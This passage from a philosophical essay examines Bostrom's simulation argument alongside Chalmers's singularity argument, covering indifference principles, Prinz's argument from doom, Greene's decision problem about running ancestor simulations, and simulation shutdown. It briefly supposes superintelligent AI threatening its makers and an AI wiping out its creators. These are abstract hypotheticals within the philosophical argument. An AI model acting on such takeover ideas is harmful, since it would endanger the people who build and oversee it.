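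In 2011 Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki reported a mistake in the formula, which overlooks the possibility that civilisations that run simulations had unusually few people before they reached that stage. If all other civilisations had a hundred times as many people, only half of all people would be simulated, given the figures above. The mistake is easy to repair, because a civilisation that can run a million simulations can probably run a hundred million.

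The formula doesn't establish which of the three alternatives is true. Thomas points out in *Simulation Expectation* that Bostrom never argued that simulated people outnumber the rest, and Bostrom seems to have ended up with a credence of about one third that they do. Harris cites Bostrom as giving about 20 per cent to the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. Godfrey-Smith (2023) reports that Chalmers gives scenarios of this sort about 25 per cent. The 99 per cent figure in the worked case depends on three inputs that nobody has measured.

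### Minds, indifference and evidence

The argument assumes that simulated people are conscious. If they aren't, each of us can rule out being simulated because we have experiences. Greene says that most philosophers of mind accept substrate independence, the thesis that a mental state can occur in any material that carries out the right computations. He adds that simulated people are supposed to behave as real ones would, which would require nearly the same computations as a human mind performs. But similar behavior doesn't always require similar computations, since Block's machine behaves like a person while computing almost nothing, using a table of stored conversations. Still, outsiders who wanted an accurate copy of their past would probably find it easier to copy how people think than to write down every reply in advance.

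According to Godfrey-Smith, whether minds are substrate-independent affects what kinds of simulation we might inhabit, and on what hardware. Even if no computer can be conscious, an advanced civilisation could keep brains alive and feed them a virtual world. There might be far fewer such people, since each would need a living brain, and they would not be artificial intelligences.

Bostrom also needs a principle that links the share of people who are simulated to the probability that we are. He illustrates it with a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 99 per cent of people carry it and you have no information about your own DNA, you should be 99 per cent confident that you carry it too. The philosopher Brian Weatherson criticised this use of the principle of indifference in 2003, and Bostrom replied two years later. A critic can say that the simulation case differs from the DNA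 case, because someone who sees a real tree has evidence about trees that a simulated person lacks, however similar their experiences feel. That account of evidence may be right, but it doesn't help much, because a person who wonders whether the world is simulated doesn't know which kind of evidence they have.

Accepting self-indication, the principle that one's own existence favours hypotheses with many observers, makes a large difference. Suppose you start with equal confidence in the three alternatives, and the third implies a hundred simulated people for every unsimulated one. Because the third then contains 101 times as many observers as either of the others, its probability rises from a third to about 98 per cent. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to self-indication in 2012, so his 25 per cent looks low by that standard. Alternatively, the example is another reason to distrust self-indication,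 since it produces near-certainty so easily.

Another objection is that the argument undermines its own evidence. What we know about computers comes from our world. If our world is a simulation, the physics outside may be completely different, and we know nothing about what computers there can do. The usual reply is that this objection applies only if we are simulated, in which case the argument's conclusion is true anyway. If we aren't simulated, our evidence about computers is sound and leads to the three alternatives.

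The philosopher Jonathan Birch made a related point in 2013. As Greene reports it, the argument succeeds only if we have as much evidence for its assumptions as we do for having two real human hands, and Birch thinks we don't. Greene answers, following Chalmers, that simulated hands are real hands. Learning that the world consists of bits would tell us something surprising about what hands are made of, much as people once learned that hands are mostly empty space.

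These replies support the claim that one of the three alternatives is true, but not the numerical estimates. If we live in an ancestor simulation, the outsiders have copied their own past, so our estimates of what computers can do should roughly hold for their world too. But if somebody invented our world from scratch, we can't use those estimates to work out how many simulations the inventors run.

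### Prinz's argument from doom

Prinz turned the simulation argument against Chalmers. He objected that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much, because if it worked, it would show that the singularity already exists. Chalmers restates the argument in his reply, and it goes roughly like this.

1. If an intelligence explosion is likely, there will be superintelligent beings, and they will create simulated ones.
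2. Simulated beings will then greatly outnumber unsimulated ones.
3. So we are probably simulated.
4. So our makers are superintelligent, and the explosion has already happened.
5. If we reached AI++, we would threaten our makers.
6. So they will probably destroy us before we get there.

Awret summarises the result as a dilemma. Either we are already uploads (minds running on a computer) and the singularity is here, or we are not uploads and the singularity won't happen. Prinz thought we are doomed in both cases, though Awret adds that Prinz also thought we have nothing to worry about. If we aren't simulated, the doom comes from ordinary causes such as disease, environmental destruction and weapons.

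Prinz's argument doesn't refute Chalmers, because Chalmers's conclusion holds only absent defeaters, and being destroyed by one's makers is a defeater. It even supports part of his case, since on Prinz's account at least one civilisation has produced AI++. But it could make the conclusion less important in practice, because an explosion that always happens to somebody else would be of little concern to us.

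Chalmers had some sympathy with the first half of the argument but disputed the second. He thought it quite likely that the great majority of simulations in the history of the universe run unobserved. Their makers would then face little danger of a leak and have little reason to destroy anyone, so, he wrote, "our future is unthreatened".

If nobody is watching our simulation, it seems unlikely that anybody would shut it down out of fear, but it could still end for other reasons. A computing job left to run overnight usually has a limit on time or memory, which the computer enforces automatically. And if outsiders run millions of worlds to gather statistics, each one presumably stops when it has supplied its data, which could be before our intelligence explosion.

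A better reply to Prinz is to dispute step 6 directly. Outsiders who are worried about a simulated superintelligence can slow its world down and examine it at leisure. They may also want to see what happens, since a simulation meant for studying AI would be wasted if it always stopped just before superintelligence appeared. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) makes a similar argument against a smaller danger, that outsiders might end our world because we have begun to suspect they exist. Probably every civilisation goes through a stage of wondering whether it is simulated, so a faithful simulation has to include that stage, and outsiders have no more reason to panic at it than at their insiders' discovery of science.

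### Worlds that cost too much

Outsiders might end a simulation to save computing power as well as out of fear. Bostrom noted in his 2003 paper that simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take more computing power than the host could spare. If so, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman.

Suppose that insiders build a computer like the one in Bostrom's example, which could simulate an estimated one million complete human histories a second. Even if the host needed only one operation for each of that computer's operations, running it for one second would take about as much computation as simulating a million human histories. Outsiders interested in history would have an obvious reason to stop the simulation at that point.

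An intelligence explosion need not add much to the host's computing load, at least early on. Simulating eight billion human brains at 10¹⁶ operations a second each takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. A leading AI chip performs about 10¹⁵, so if the host runs minds and chips equally efficiently, it would take 80 billion chips to double its load, far more than anyone has built. Better software adds nothing to the load. The load would become a problem only when the resulting superintelligence started turning planets into computers.

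Greene develops Bostrom's remark into an argument about what a civilisation should do when it can build ancestor simulations. He begins with what he calls the hanging problem. A simulation that contains simulations, which contain further simulations, would never finish. Programmers today usually solve such problems by stopping the program. The simulators could instead modify the simulated world, for example by making its people lose interest in computers, but then it would no longer resemble the history they wanted to study. Greene calls this the relevance problem. It is worst for research into questions such as what caused the First World War, which needs a great many runs with slightly different starting conditions and otherwise realistic people.

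The hanging problem seems less serious than Greene suggests. The amount of host computation a simulated computer needs depends on how many operations it performs, not on what it computes. If insiders have one planet-sized machine, it needs the same amount whether it proves theorems or simulates their ancestors, and the deeper levels run more slowly. A finite simulated machine therefore limits the demand on the host in both cases, although Greene says that nested simulations, unlike ordinary technology, make that demand unbounded. Besides stopping or changing the program, outsiders can let the whole world slow down, which takes them more time but leaves the history intact.

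### Margaret's choice

In Greene's main example, a computer scientist called Margaret writes a program to simulate millions of variations on her own past. Each simulation takes a few seconds to run and is indistinguishable from real life to the Margaret inside it. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program herself. In the others, she lives out a natural lifespan. Once the program is finished, the Margaret who wrote it has to decide whether to run it.

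| | Margaret is not simulated | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She doesn't run it | 0 | 0 |

The simulated Margarets reason as she does, so her decision is evidence about theirs. If she decides to run the program, the original Margaret probably did too, and there are millions of simulated Margarets for every original one. The expected value of running it is therefore very close to −1. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one should expect on learning that one has performed it, so under that theory she should not run the program.

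Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it would cause, and it is hard to derive any advice from it in this case. The more confident Margaret is that she will run the program, the more likely it is that she is simulated and that running it would kill her, which is a reason to refrain. But as she becomes confident that she will refrain, it becomes more likely that she isn't simulated and that running the program would be safe and rewarding. Some causal decision theorists accept that her deliberation never settles. Greene sides with those who find it plainly irrational to run the program.

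If Margaret expects to refrain for reasons that the original Margaret would share, she should conclude that nobody ever ran the program and that she isn't simulated. Greene thinks much the same is true of whole civilisations. Physicists would not have gone ahead with the Large Hadron Collider if it had carried even a 0.001 per cent chance of destroying the world, unless the rewards were extreme. A civilisation with that attitude to risk would not run ancestor simulations, and if nearly all civilisations have it, Bostrom's second alternative is true.

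"Nearly all" is a strong condition. With the earlier figures of 1 per cent for $f_p$ and a million simulations each, the simulated share of people stays below 1 per cent only if no more than about one posthuman civilisation in a million runs them. Greene answers that the same doubt applies to any dangerous technology. If civilisations can't keep reckless individuals from using nuclear weapons or nanobots, they destroy themselves, and the first alternative is true. But the comparison fails for civilisations that aren't simulated. Releasing nanobots would destroy such a civilisation, whereas running ancestor simulations doesn't harm it and creates vast numbers of simulated people. The civilisations that run simulations therefore survive, and even a tiny proportion of them is enough to make the third alternative true.

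Greene extends the argument to experiments. In 2012 three physicists, including Martin Savage of the University of Washington, proposed looking for signs of a simulation in high-energy cosmic rays, which might show traces of a coarse grid underlying space. Greene compares this to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. A negative result proves very little, because a good simulation would leave no trace. A positive result might lead whoever runs the simulation to stop it, because a world whose people have proof that they are simulated is no longer a good copy of an unsimulated one. This doesn't contradict Slate Star Codex, because philosophers in an unsimulated world would also speculate about simulations, and the copy becomes inaccurate only if its people discover something that people outside could not.

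### Chalmers's premises inside a simulation

If our minds run on outsiders' computers, then we are AI by Chalmers's definition, and his first premise is already true. But this satisfies the premise too easily, and it causes trouble for the second premise, which says that AI+ follows within decades of AI. People have existed for about 300,000 years by our calendar, so if they were all AI, AI+ has taken far longer than decades to follow.

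Restricting the premises to what the inhabitants of a given world build seems better than measuring the delay in the host's time, in which all of human history may have taken a fraction of a second. The restriction recovers the argument Chalmers intended, but the first premise needs support again, because the outsiders' success at making us doesn't show that we can do the same with the physics they gave us. Their success would at least show that human minds can run on some kind of computer. Searle and Block would have to give up their objection, since we are conscious. Lucas and Penrose could still say that the host must be a very unusual computer.

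The evolutionary argument depends on how much of our past the host simulated. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that rerunning the evolution of nervous systems would take at least 200 times as many operations as all the human minds in history, and at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many. Outsiders with limited computing power would have reason to start the simulation a few thousand years ago, or last century, with fossils already in place. In that case, evolution would not have produced anyone in our world. If the fossils are copies of real ones, they are still evidence about the outsiders' own evolution, and the argument can rest on that instead of ours. If the fossils were invented, the argument fails, and so does the evidence from octopuses and crows.

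The emulation argument assumes that brains produce behaviour. That would be false if the host ran our minds as separate programs, like those of the insiders who find an empty box when they look inside a head. Our heads aren't empty, and damage to particular parts of the brain causes fairly predictable losses, so a host that ran minds separately would have to fake the link between brain and behaviour in detail. Outsiders might still run minds separately to save computing power, filling in the details of a brain only when somebody looks at it. A scan would then record details that don't produce behaviour, and a computer that ran the scan might produce nothing intelligent. Successful emulation of even a simple animal's brain would count against this possibility.

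| Kind of simulation | Are we AI? | Evolutionary argument | Emulation argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host ran our whole past as physics | yes | works as before | works as before |
| Recent start, with a past copied from the host world | yes | works only through the outsiders' own evolution | works as before |
| Recent start, with an invented past | yes | fails | works as before |
| Minds run as separate programs | yes | depends on how much past the host ran | fails |
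| Living brains fed a virtual world | no | depends on how much past the host ran | depends on whether the brains we study match the living ones |

Neither failure matters much for AI that comes from machine learning, because machine learning works on the chips we have, whatever they are ultimately made of. The extension premise is also almost unaffected, since people can try to improve a working method without knowing anything about the host.

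The host computer's limits could make the amplification premise false. But insiders don't notice when their world slows down, so AI++ could still arrive "within decades" in our years while the host takes millennia. Insiders are limited by the host's memory, which slowing down doesn't enlarge, and by the outsiders' patience. If the memory runs out before AI++, the insiders never had the capacity to build it, and the premise is false. The premise still stands if the outsiders get bored and stop the program, because the insiders had the capacity.

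Shutdown is then a more final defeater than those Chalmers listed. He could allow for wars and bans because his conclusion leaves people centuries to recover, but they cannot recover if the host stops. This risk affects the overall forecast only to the extent that one believes we live in a simulation. Someone who accepts Chalmers's 25 per cent, and thinks that outsiders end half of all simulated worlds before AI++, should put the chance of defeat by this route at 12.5 per cent. Prinz's confident prediction of doom requires both figures to be close to 100 per cent.

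### How the two arguments depend on each other

The philosopher Dainton (2012) connects the two arguments in his contribution to the symposium, *On singularities and simulations*. He considers a world in which each generation of AI designs a better one. Superintelligent AIs with enormous computing power could create virtual worlds far larger and more complex than any we can build, and we may already live in one. According to Awret, Dainton concludes that this possibility may be considerably more likely than it seems. Dainton also asks whether moral scruples would stop future AIs from creating virtual lives for entertainment or experiments, which is in effect a question about $f_I$. If superintelligent AIs usually had such scruples, an intelligence explosion would raise the number of civilisations able to simulate their ancestors and lower the share that do.

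The simulation argument is about civilisations with vast computing power, and an intelligence explosion is the quickest known route to it. Doubts about an explosion should therefore lower one's confidence that we are simulated. Suppose that Bostrom's figures hold if explosions are common among civilisations, but that otherwise only one civilisation in a hundred million ever reaches the posthuman stage. Someone who puts the chance that explosions are common at 50 per cent should then put the chance that we are simulated at about 50 per cent. If they lower the first estimate to 10 per cent, the second should fall to about 10 per cent.

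Beliefs about whether we are simulated also affect how common we should expect explosions to be, and this effect is stronger. Suppose the first of these people becomes certain that we aren't simulated. This is what we would expect if explosions are rare, but it would have only a 1 in 101 chance of being true if they are common. The person's confidence that explosions are common should therefore drop from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. This calculation illustrates the second half of Prinz's dilemma, which looks like a serious problem for anyone who expects an explosion but is sure of living in the original world.

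Confidence in explosions falls less if we doubt that superintelligent civilisations run ancestor simulations. If there is an even chance that they do, the same certainty lowers that confidence only from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent. It falls even less for anyone who thinks that simulated people wouldn't be conscious, because Chalmers defined intelligence by behaviour and his argument doesn't need conscious machines. The simulation argument doesn't strictly need an explosion either. A civilisation that improved its computers slowly for a million years could run as many simulations as one that did it in a decade. Even an AI that wiped out its makers might simulate them, so a species' extinction wouldn't always prevent simulations of its history.

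An intelligence explosion in our world would be evidence both for and against our being simulated. It would show that civilisations like ours can get that far, which raises $f_p$ and makes it likelier that we are simulated. Bostrom thought that being about to switch on our own ancestor simulations would be very strong evidence for the third alternative. We could not be living in a simulation we ran ourselves, so ours would matter only as evidence about other civilisations. But we would also have survived the stage at which outsiders are supposed to end the simulation. If the prior chance of a simulation is 25 per cent and outsiders end half of simulated worlds before AI++, survival alone lowers that chance to about 14 per cent. Which effect is larger depends on how often outsiders stop a simulated explosion, which insiders cannot easily estimate because they have no record of the worlds that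 ended.
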